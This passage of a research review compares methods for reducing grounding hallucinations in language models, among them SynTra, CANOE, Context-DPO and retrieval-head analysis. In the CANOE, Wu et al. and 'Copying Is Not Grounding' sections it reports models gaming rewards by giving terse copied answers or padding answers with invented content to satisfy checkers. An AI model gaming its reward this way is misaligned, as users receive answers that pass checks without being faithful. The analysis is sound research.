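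There appears to be no published replication of SynTra on newer models. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which generates training data for search systems.

Later researchers have discussed the original method without rerunning it. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) argues that the method can't teach a model to tell factual passages from misleading ones, because it changes the prompt and not the model's internal reasoning. This reason is weak, since the added vectors influence everything the model computes after reading them. Telling factual passages from misleading ones is also a different problem from the one Jones and colleagues set out to solve, since an answer that repeats a false passage is still grounded. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their own dataset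 of true and fictitious passages and did not compare the result with SynTra.

Outside researchers could replicate the experiment today only on open models, because training a postfix by gradient descent requires tracing the loss back through the whole network, which takes access to the model's weights. The names task would also have to be harder, or a strong current model would learn little from it. Longer documents would make the test more useful too. The FACTS Grounding requests run to 32,000 tokens, about sixteen times what Orca and Vicuna could read, and nobody seems to have tested whether a postfix trained on lists of names has any effect at that length.

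## Why training more of the model can increase hallucination

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 13 billion weights, did better than the postfix on the names task but often increased hallucination on real documents. After full fine-tuning on names alone, Orca's average hallucination rate rose from 25.8% to 31.3% and Vicuna's from 35.9% to 58.2%.

### The other training runs

Jones and colleagues trained each model in four ways, using full fine-tuning or a postfix, with or without the reference data. The table shows the judged hallucination rates as percentages.

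| Model | Training | Search answers | Meeting questions | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | Full, names only | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| Orca | Full, with reference data | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Orca | Postfix, names only | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Orca | Postfix, with reference data | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
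| Vicuna | None | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | Full, names only | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Vicuna | Full, with reference data | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| Vicuna | Postfix, names only | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna | Postfix, with reference data | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |

Many of these increases were too large to be chance, unlike most of the postfix's improvements. Orca's hallucination rate on search answers nearly doubled after full fine-tuning on names alone, a rise of almost seven standard errors. Vicuna's rose by about 25 points on both search answers and meeting questions.

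Adding reference data lowered Vicuna's average from 58.2% to 33.7%, slightly below the untrained model's, but Orca's average stayed at about 31%. With the postfix, adding reference data helped both models.

The number of trained weights can't be the whole explanation. The names-only postfix has only 51,200 trained weights, yet it raised Vicuna's hallucination rate on clinical notes to 83.1%, compared with 66.3% after full fine-tuning. With reference data, the two methods almost tied on Vicuna. Full fine-tuning did better on search answers, where it lowered the rate by 5.1 points (about 2.7 standard errors), a clearer improvement than any the postfix achieved on Vicuna. The evidence against training the whole model therefore comes mainly from Orca.

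Even there, the comparison was somewhat unfair because Jones and colleagues tuned the postfix settings on Orca but copied the full fine-tuning settings from Vicuna's original training recipe. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer examples might have done less damage.

The effect of the reference data is also hard to isolate. Every run used 100,000 examples, so the runs with reference data had only 50,000 names prompts. Some of Vicuna's recovery could come from training on fewer lists of names. A run on 50,000 names prompts alone would have separated the two effects, but Jones and colleagues don't report one.

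### Line breaks as a spurious attribute

Jones and colleagues suspect that a model picks up more spurious attributes under full fine-tuning. For example, a correct answer to the names task is a comma-separated list on a single line, so a model could learn to associate line breaks with wrong answers and stop using them. When asked to list items from a document, it might then write "The items are:" and end its answer, because the next token would have been a line break.

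To test this, they counted how many outputs contained at least one line break. The next table gives the results for clinical notes, along with the judged hallucination rate and the average number of grounded and ungrounded entities per note.

| Model | Training | Hallucination rate (%) | Notes with a line break (%) | Grounded entities | Ungrounded entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 47.0 | 88.4 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
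| Orca | Full, names only | 45.4 | 16.9 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Orca | Full, with reference data | 47.0 | 77.8 | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| Orca | Postfix, names only | 44.8 | 86.5 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| Orca | Postfix, with reference data | 28.6 | 88.4 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna | None | 50.2 | 83.1 | 17.6 | 9.4 |
| Vicuna | Full, names only | 66.3 | 22.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna | Full, with reference data | 50.5 | 82.6 | 14.5 | 5.3 |
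| Vicuna | Postfix, names only | 83.1 | 28.5 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| Vicuna | Postfix, with reference data | 42.3 | 57.0 | 15.0 | 6.3 |

Before training, 83.1% of Vicuna's notes contained a line break. This fell to 28.5% with the postfix trained only on names, but only to 57.0% when training also included reference data. Training on names evidently changed the model's formatting, which has nothing to do with grounding.

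Orca's results suggest that the lost line breaks did not cause hallucinations. Full fine-tuning on names alone cut the share of its notes with a line break from 88.4% to 16.9%, but the hallucination rate barely changed. The postfix with reference data left the share of notes with a line break unchanged, and the hallucination rate fell by 18 points. Vicuna's results are more consistent with a causal link, since the two runs with the fewest line breaks also had the highest hallucination rates. But Vicuna's lowest hallucination rate came from a run that had lost about a third of its line breaks.

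Avoiding line breaks can't explain most of the increase in hallucination on the other two tasks. It can spoil only answers that would have contained line breaks, and only 2.2% of Vicuna's original answers to meeting questions did. It could therefore have raised the hallucination rate on those questions by about 2 points at most, but the rate rose by 25.5 points after full fine-tuning on names. On search answers, the limit is about 7 points, and the rate rose by 25.1.

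It is also unclear why an answer that breaks off should count as a hallucination. An answer that stops at "The items are:" is useless, but it doesn't invent anything. Either the model writes something ungrounded in place of the missing list, or the judge marks down incomplete answers. Jones and colleagues publish no examples of these outputs, so it is hard to tell which.

They describe line breaks as one spurious attribute that was easy to anticipate and count, and they expect there to be others. Correct answers to the names task are also very short and contain no sentences, and a model that learned to write that way could damage a clinical note much more than a missing line break would. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has identified which habits the models learned or shown that removing them lowers the hallucination rate.

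### What the reference penalty preserves

The reference loss is useful because nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance. The original answers to the 50,000 SQuAD prompts presumably contain full sentences and some line breaks, so the loss penalizes a model that stops writing either. Jones and colleagues compare this to PPO-ptx, which mixes ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning for a similar purpose.

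The penalty falls on good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the original model has a 20% chance of adding an invented date to an answer. If training lowers that chance to 5%, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.95) ≈ 0.14

Raising the chance of inventing a date to 45% would bring about the same penalty. The penalty is zero only if the model keeps inventing dates 20% of the time. Jones and colleagues add that the model might even learn to treat the features that truly mark hallucination as spurious.

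It is unclear how much this limited the gains, because the paper doesn't report how often the original models hallucinate on the SQuAD prompts. One could find out by judging the 50,000 reference answers once, before training, and discarding the ungrounded ones. This would take far less work than judging new outputs at every step, but it would bring back some of the dependence on a judge that the synthetic task was meant to avoid.

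### Where the measures disagree

After full fine-tuning on names alone, Vicuna's notes had an average of only 1.4 ungrounded entities, the fewest of any run in the table. But they also had only 0.2 grounded ones, a loss of 99%, so a typical note contained no medical detail from the consultation. Jones and colleagues think that Vicuna overfitted to the names task, learning the training examples too narrowly, and they warn against using this version of the method.

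The names-only postfix halved Vicuna's ungrounded entities, from 9.4 to 4.7 per note, but the judged hallucination rate rose from 50.2% to 83.1%. Both can happen because more notes can contain inventions even as the total number of inventions falls. For example, 50 notes with four inventions each contain 200 in total, while 83 notes with one or two each may contain only 100.

Alternatively, many of the new errors may not involve new terms. If a patient asks about aspirin and the note records that she takes it daily, "aspirin" counts as a grounded entity even though the statement is invented. The judge may also have penalised notes for being badly formed. These explanations would have different implications for a clinic, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

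Whether full fine-tuning is worse than the postfix also depends on the measure. With reference data, full fine-tuning reduced ungrounded entities by 36.5% for Orca and 43.2% for Vicuna, compared with 19.2% and 32.3% for the postfix. But it also removed more grounded entities, 12.2% and 17.6% compared with 1.4% and 14.8%. The judge found no improvement in either model's notes after full fine-tuning with reference data.

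Orca's hallucination increased most clearly on search answers and meeting questions, for which there are no entity counts. Overlap with human-written answers, measured by ROUGE-1, gives some independent evidence. On meeting questions, full fine-tuning on names alone lowered this score from 34.3 to 24.0 for Orca and from 33.8 to 14.8 for Vicuna. The answers clearly got worse, but the score would fall whether they left out relevant content or invented content.

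### Small updates and unfamiliar data

Other researchers have found that updating a whole model can improve its performance on data like the training examples but worsen it on data that differs from them. Their experiments don't measure hallucination, but they help assess whether Jones and colleagues' explanation is plausible.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting pretrained image classifiers. Full fine-tuning updated every weight, while linear probing updated only the last layer, which turns the network's features (its internal description of an image) into a label. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those used in training (85.1% against 82.9%). It was less accurate on ten sets of less familiar images, such as photographs when the training images were sketches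 (59.3% against 66.2%).

They explain this with a simple model, of which the following is a small numerical version. Let the prediction be

y = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features and v is the last layer. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂. The features start out correct, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but v starts at 0.5. In every training example, x₂ happens to be 0.

If training adjusts only v, it rises to 1 and the model is correct on every input. If training adjusts everything in small steps, v and b₁ change together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.83 and b₁ = 1.20. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training example involves x₂. The model now fits the training data perfectly but gives x₂ only 83% of its proper weight. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

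The analogy with SynTra is imperfect because a language model fine-tuned on names keeps its existing last layer. In the image experiments, the last layer was new and usually started with random values, and the features shifted while it learned. When Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then updated all the weights, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose to 68.9%, better than either method alone. So updating every weight isn't harmful in itself. Full fine-tuning also did better than training only the last layer when the pretrained features were weaker or when the new images closely resembled the training images.

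Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the unfamiliar images themselves, but full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. If language models behave similarly, tuning these settings in SynTra would have reduced the harm to Orca without making full fine-tuning the better choice.

A related talk, *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, extends the argument to training only a prefix, which is closer to SynTra's postfix. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) has the nearest comparison with figures for language models. They trained Google's T5 model on SQuAD, which SynTra later used for its reference prompts, and tested it on questions about other kinds of text. One version updated all the weights, and another learned only some input vectors. The scores are F1,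 which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Test data | All weights | Input vectors only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (same as training) | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The input vectors did better on four of the six new datasets, and their average advantage across all six was 2.0 points. Without TextbookQA, the average advantage disappears. Lester and colleagues also trained T5 to recognise paraphrases. The input vectors had an advantage of 3.2 points in accuracy when trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on news sentences, but only 0.5 points when trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions.

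This modestly supports small updates, but the transfer is much easier than SynTra's because the model answers questions about a passage in both training and testing. A low F1 score also doesn't mean the model invented anything, since it may have copied the wrong phrase from the passage.

### How far the outputs move

SynTra uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate supplied answers. Several recent papers compare SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from rewards instead.

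*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a navigation task and a card game, then tested it under changed rules. In the text version of the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". RL raised its accuracy per step under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. In the text version of the card game, the face cards all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

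A score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing, so the model had probably kept answering with compass directions. This would be much like a model that stops using line breaks because correct lists of names have none. Neither task involves answering from a document, though, and the paper's title overstates the contrast between SFT and RL, since the RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT. When Chu and colleagues tried the card game without that initial SFT, every run failed. RL also couldn't fix a model that had been through too much SFT.

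The choice of training data may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide more direct evidence in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained with SFT.

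Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task. In a small image experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. When they chose SFT targets in the image experiment to be as close as possible to the original model's outputs, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

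This fits SynTra better than an explanation based on the number of trained weights, because even a postfix of 51,200 numbers can greatly change a model's outputs. The names task also requires a large change. If the original model gives an acceptable answer with probability P, a model that always gives one must have a divergence from the original, KL(trained ‖ original), of at least −ln P. Orca and Vicuna were exactly right less than 1% of the time, so the minimum is above 4.6. They kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time, so if any such answer were acceptable, the minimum would be only about 1.8. Requiring one exact answer made the loss easy to compute but may also have pushed the models further from their original behaviour than reducing hallucination required.

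Forgetting differs from hallucinating. Shenfeld and colleagues used benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, none of which tests whether answers stay within a document. Their account also doesn't explain why reference data helped Vicuna but not Orca under full fine-tuning. Jones and colleagues don't report how far training shifted each model's outputs on the names prompts. Measuring this would need no judge, and would show whether the runs that hallucinated most on documents also shifted the most.

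## Reinforcement learning on short synthetic answers and its effect on long ones

The names task trains a model to imitate one exact answer, which for Orca and Vicuna was very different from what they would have written. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own answers when they are right. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, used it to train models on short questions about synthetic passages, then tested them on summaries and other long answers. Their method, CANOE, reduced grounding errors in long answers, but only after they added a reward for long answers.

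### Passages that contradict common knowledge

Half of CANOE's training questions use a counterfactual context, which Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already tried in *Context-DPO*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write passages about them, and replaced some details with false ones. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American and Željko Komšić becomes president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model that follows the passage answers Komšić, while one that relies on memory answers Charles III.

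Context-DPO applies DPO to pairs of such answers, treating the one that follows the passage as preferred. On questions with one altered fact, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that followed the passage rose from 35.8% to 69.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised it only to 36.9%. The training and test questions came from ConFiQA, a dataset that Bi and colleagues built for this purpose. They acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively on ordinary retrieval.

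Si and colleagues later ran Context-DPO on a wider set of tasks. It again helped Llama 3 8B on ConFiQA, but the share of fully supported answers on three long-form tasks rose by only about one point. Accuracy on FaithEval, another set of counterfactual questions, fell from 52.0% to 37.5%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, two of the three long-form scores fell. Learning to accept an altered fact therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from inventing details in a summary. Accepting an altered fact requires choosing between two competing answers, but a detail invented in a summary often contradicts nothing in the text.

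### How CANOE builds its questions and rewards

A Wikidata fact has three parts, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). Si and colleagues collected about 30,000 facts on popular subjects and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for the ones they used. The last part of the fact is the answer, so a program can check a response by comparing two strings. The final dataset has 10,000 questions:

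- 2,000 straightforward questions, where the passage states the answer directly
- 2,000 multi-step questions, where the model has to connect two to four facts
- 1,000 mixed questions, where up to three passages on different subjects appear in random order
- 5,000 counterfactual questions, built in the same three ways after GPT-4o has replaced the true answer with a similar but false one

The counterfactual questions keep a model from earning the reward by answering from memory.

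For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

R = R_short + R_long + R_format

R_short is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the expected one, and R_format is 1 if the response has all three sections in the required layout. To score the long answer, the training program replaces the passage with it and prompts the model with the question again. R_long is 1 if the model then gives the right short answer.

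Suppose the passage gives Italy as Super Mario's place of origin. A response with the long answer "Super Mario originated in Italy" and the short answer "Italy" earns all three points. If the long answer is only "Super Mario is a popular video game character", the short answer can still be right, but the response will probably earn two points, because the model is likely to answer "Japan" from memory when it sees only that sentence. If the passage were true, the same uninformative sentence could earn all three points, because the answer from memory would be correct.

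GRPO then compares seven responses to each question and makes the better ones more likely. This requires no human labels or separate judge model, although computing R_long means running the model a second time for every response.

### When only the short answer counted

In early experiments, Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers. The table compares that run on Llama 3 8B with the full method and with three versions that each leave out one kind of question. Accuracy is the average on short tasks. The faithfulness score is the percentage of long answers in which MiniCheck, a small model that compares statements with a source text, finds every statement supported. The judged hallucination rate is 100 minus this score. Quality is GPT-4o's rating of how readable and coherent the long answers are.

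| Training | Short-answer accuracy | Long-answer faithfulness | Long-answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Short answers only | 66.6 | not reported | 23.5 |
| Full method | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| Full method, no multi-step questions | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Full method, no mixed questions | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Full method, no counterfactual questions | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

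Reinforcement learning on short answers alone raised short-answer accuracy by almost 15 points, but the model could no longer write long answers. Testing only on tasks like the training data would have missed this failure. Asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, the model wrote "Comedy clubs". Asked what type of dance a passage described and how to define it, the model wrote "Ballet".

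These answers make no claims, so a checker has nothing to mark as unsupported. A model that always answered this way could get a near-perfect faithfulness score, which is why Si and colleagues left the score out.

They describe the failure as copying spans from the context, but one of their three published examples isn't an exact copy. The model simplified a passage about the games *Pokémon Red* and *Green* to "Pocket Monsters Red and Green", although the words "Pocket Monsters" don't appear in the passage as printed. The model had learned to be very brief more reliably than to stick to the text. Every correct answer in training was a few words long, so brevity is a spurious attribute here, much like the missing line breaks in SynTra.

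The reward may not be the only cause. This run's system message differed from the full method's and asked for "a concise response". If Si and colleagues kept it for the long tasks, as they did with CANOE's own message, the model may partly have been following that instruction. Testing the untrained model with the same message would have shown how much of the damage came from training.

### Results on longer documents

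The next table shows the full method's effect on Llama 3 8B, starting with the task most like the training data. Exact match is the percentage of short answers identical to the expected answer.

| Task | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual questions (ConFiQA) | Exact match | 49.2 | 73.5 | +24.3 |
| Questions about retrieved passages (FollowRAG) | Exact match | 31.1 | 40.9 | +9.8 |
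| News summaries (XSum) | Faithfulness | 64.2 | 74.4 | +10.2 |
| Simplified texts (WikiLarge) | Faithfulness | 77.1 | 84.4 | +7.3 |
| Long answers from a passage (CLAPNQ) | Faithfulness | 58.5 | 64.9 | +6.4 |

ConFiQA closely resembles the training data, because Si and colleagues built that data from the same 41 kinds of relation and chose popular subjects in the same way. The gain on the other tasks was less than half as large. Still, the judged hallucination rate on news summaries fell from 35.8% to 25.6%, and the three long-form changes are about 5, 4 and 2 standard errors, assuming independent samples. This is firmer evidence of transfer than most of the SynTra results. CANOE also did better on XSum than SCOPE, which was trained on news summaries and scored 70.3%.

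The gains don't always shrink as documents differ more from the training data. On VCSUM, a set of Chinese meeting transcripts, Llama 3 8B's summary score rose from 42.2 to 65.2, although it was trained on English passages, with inputs of at most 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o judged these summaries, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the MiniCheck scores.

Some of the other gains probably reflect unusually low starting points. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by 28.3 points on simplified texts but started at 57.8%, far below the untrained 14B version's 82.3%. The untrained 32B version scored only 20.2% on news summaries. A model of that size is unlikely to invent something in four out of five summaries, so it may have been adding remarks that the checker counted as unsupported. Training a model to follow a fixed layout could remove such remarks without making the summaries more faithful.

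The exact-match scores have a similar problem. On FiQA, which asks the same questions as ConFiQA but with true passages, Llama 3 8B's exact match rose from 11.4% to 82.7%. Its accuracy, which only requires the right answer to appear somewhere in the response, rose from 59.3% to 84.9%. Before training, the model often gave the right answer but surrounded it with other words. FiQA alone contributes 8.9 points of the 22.6-point average improvement that Si and colleagues report. The average improvement based on accuracy is 16.2 points.

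In the CANOE paper, the 8B model beat GPT-4o overall, by 73.6 to 65.3 on the accuracy-based average. But GPT-4o did better on all three long-form tasks and was more accurate on retrieved passages. CANOE's lead came from short questions whose passages always contained the answer, especially the counterfactual ones. On ConFiQA, its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4o.

A more serious difficulty is that the trained and untrained models received different prompts. CANOE kept its training prompt during the tests, so it reasoned about the passage before answering. The untrained models got a plain request, such as "refer to the passage and provide a summary." Some of the improvement could come from this extra reasoning. Jones and colleagues avoided the problem in SynTra by giving the original and trained models the same instruction. Si and colleagues don't report how an untrained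 model performs with CANOE's prompt, a control that would have been easy to run and very informative.

### Supervised training on the same questions

Si and colleagues also trained the models on the 10,000 short answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 70.3%, but its accuracy on retrieved passages fell from 44.8% to 21.0%, and all three long-form faithfulness scores fell by two to three points. SynTra's full fine-tuning similarly improved results on the synthetic task but worsened them on document tasks.

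The size of the drop depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 3.6 points on retrieved passages, but between 4 and 8 points on each long-form task. The retrieval score isn't purely a measure of grounding, because retrieved passages don't always contain the answer and a correct answer from memory still counts. A model that relies more on the passage can therefore lose points for doing what it was trained to do. However, CANOE also trains models to rely on the passage, and their retrieval accuracy went up.

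The two runs differed in what the model learned to write as well as in training method, so the method alone may not explain why reinforcement learning transferred and supervised training didn't. The supervised model was trained to give short answers, while CANOE was also trained to write reasoning and full sentences. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a model on complete three-part responses that had earned full marks.

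A later experiment suggests that the form of the answers matters a great deal. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on long answers, including the reasoning that a larger model had written before each one. The share of tasks it completed on CL-bench, a collection of long-document tasks, rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions without this fine-tuning raised the share to only 16.9%.

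### Which questions mattered

When Si and colleagues removed one kind of question, they replaced it with easier or factual ones to keep the total at 10,000. Each replacement lowered all three scores. Training without counterfactual questions raised long-answer faithfulness only about three points, from the untrained model's 66.6% to 69.7%, compared with eight points when they were included.

Replacing the mixed questions, which make up only a tenth of the data, lowered faithfulness by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 4.9 points lost by replacing the counterfactual half. Ignoring irrelevant passages may be closer to what a summary requires than choosing the passage's answer over one from memory. But the two losses are too close to show which kind of question matters more, and Si and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The three losses also add up to more than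 the total gain, so the kinds of question evidently work in combination.

Models trained with CANOE or Context-DPO seem to have lost little of their own knowledge. Si and colleagues found that the CANOE models kept their accuracy on common-knowledge questions asked without a passage. Context-DPO changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by at most just over two points.

### What the reward for long answers misses

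R_long checks only whether a long answer contains enough information to recover one fact. "Super Mario originated in Italy, where he won three national baking prizes" earns the same reward as the sentence without the prizes. Copying the whole passage also earns the reward, because the model can find the fact there too. Si and colleagues tried a reward based on length to address the copying problem, but it made no significant difference to the results.

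The faithfulness scores still improved, so the gap in the reward didn't cause widespread fabrication. Three PhD students also compared 90 long answers from CANOE and the original Llama 3 8B, and Si and colleagues report that CANOE hallucinated less. Practice at reading the passage may also make the rest of the answer more faithful, or the long answers in training may have been too short to leave much room for fabrication.

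One of Si and colleagues' examples is less reassuring. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen model replied that the passages didn't mention it. CANOE's model cited a television episode in which a character shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, suggested that Greeks might use the word at such celebrations, and added that it often expresses joy. Si and colleagues marked the first answer as wrong and presented the second as better. The second is more helpful, but one sitcom character's shout is weak support for a claim about Greek customs, and the untrained model's reply may have been more faithful. All of CANOE's training questions have an answer, so training never rewarded the model for pointing out that one was missing.

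Wu and colleagues applied a similar reward to much longer answers. After supervised training, they added reinforcement learning in which a judge model checked each answer against a list of required points. The CL-bench score rose from 22.8% to 24.6%, but the median answer grew from about 1,500 to 2,600 tokens. They report that the model also failed the list items about avoiding hallucination about 2% more often. They think it was writing more to satisfy more of the list, and inventing some of what it wrote. Penalising length lowered the CL-bench score to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning.

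### Later experiments with other rewards

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) is the closest successor in its use of rules. It trains models with reinforcement learning on fictional worlds generated by a program. The worlds share no facts with reality, so models can't answer any question from memory, whereas in CANOE this is true of only half the questions. The training improved performance on real questions that require connecting several facts. But those tests measure whether the final answer is right, and a model can improve on them without inventing less in a summary.

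Wu and colleagues had less success with wholly synthetic documents. They found that contexts written by a language model tended to be logically simple and alike, and that training on them improved models little, though they give no figures. They therefore started with 3,515 real documents, such as court opinions and technical standards, and had a model change the names and numbers. They kept a question only if the model that wrote the training answers did much better on it with the document than without it. This filter serves the same purpose as CANOE's counterfactual questions. Most of the improvement on CL-bench came from tasks with fictional contexts, where the success rate rose from 17.5% to 31.1% after supervised training. On public documents, it rose from 9.0% to 12.2%.

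Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) also used real documents in *LongRLVR*, pairing texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with 46,000 synthetic questions. Their model must list the sections it needs before it answers, and a program compares this list with the correct one. They argue that a reward for the final answer alone gives too little guidance. If a question needs four sections and the model has a 30% chance of finding each, finding one rarely leads to a reward, because the model finds all of the other three less than 3% of the time.

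Their extra reward uses F, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the needed sections the model listed with how many of the listed sections were needed, giving more weight to the first. If A is the reward for the final answer, the total is

A + 0.1F + 0.9AF

If the model lists five sections, including three of the four it needs, F is about 0.71. The total reward is then 1.71 if the answer is correct (A = 1) and 0.07 if it is wrong (A = 0). Chen and colleagues report that a 14B Qwen model's score rose from 73.2 to 88.9 on questions about long texts and from about 40 to 46.5 on LongBench v2, a harder test with real documents. Checking the list is exact and takes little compute, but a language model decided which sections were correct. The reward also doesn't measure invented details in the answer, and these benchmarks measure only accuracy.

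A model's answers can become more accurate while its reasoning becomes less grounded. In *GRACE* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer made a 1.7B Qwen model more accurate but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6, according to one judge. Adding a reward for each faithful step raised faithfulness to 74.6 and improved accuracy further. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) likewise found that models trained only on outcomes could do well on retrieval tasks without reasoning faithfully from what they retrieved.

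Another option is to reward dependence on the evidence directly. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-probability of a response with and without the supporting evidence in the prompt. A response that the model would have produced from memory becomes only slightly more likely with the evidence, so it receives little reward. Text copied from the evidence would presumably become much more likely, so this reward could also encourage copying.

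In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show that copying can appear even when the reward applies to long answers on real documents. They rewarded models for the share of sentences a checker found supported. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The drift penalty is the KL divergence from the original model.

| Training | Sentences supported (%) | Text copied (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
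|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for drift | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 |

With no penalty, the model behaved much like the one CANOE trained on short answers alone, writing a few words mostly copied from the passage. Each penalty reduced the copying but led to more refusals. The training data here was real, so synthetic questions can't be the whole reason for the earlier failure. A reward that very short or copied text can satisfy seems to be enough to cause it.

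Their remedy scores each sentence separately, giving credit only if the passages support it, the model hasn't mostly copied it, and it adds something to the question. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of these sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators, who did not rely on the automatic checker, found that the share of unsupported sentences from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

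This reward addresses the invented claims that R_long misses, but it needs a checker model to read the passages for every sentence, a step that synthetic tasks were meant to avoid. Training with it also made models refuse less often when the passages didn't contain an answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

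## Whether synthetic and real tasks use the same parts of the model

Jones and colleagues suspected that inventing a name and inventing a detail in a summary have overlapping causes, but they measured only what their models wrote. Other researchers have since looked inside models trained on synthetic tasks to test a more specific hypothesis, that a synthetic task improves performance on a real task when it trains the components the real task uses. If a model uses the same component to copy "Dalia Reyes" from a list and "June" from a transcript, making that component more reliable should help with both.

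### Retrieval heads

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. As the model writes a token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Feed-forward networks seem to store much of what the model memorised in training.

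Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a small number of heads do most of the copying from the context. They planted a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head copies a token if the token it weights most heavily is in the needle and is also the one the model writes next. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set that a head copies, then

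retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the share of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half or more scored zero. Further training barely changed which heads qualified. Scores in a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, so training on a synthetic task probably adjusts existing retrieval heads rather than creating new ones.

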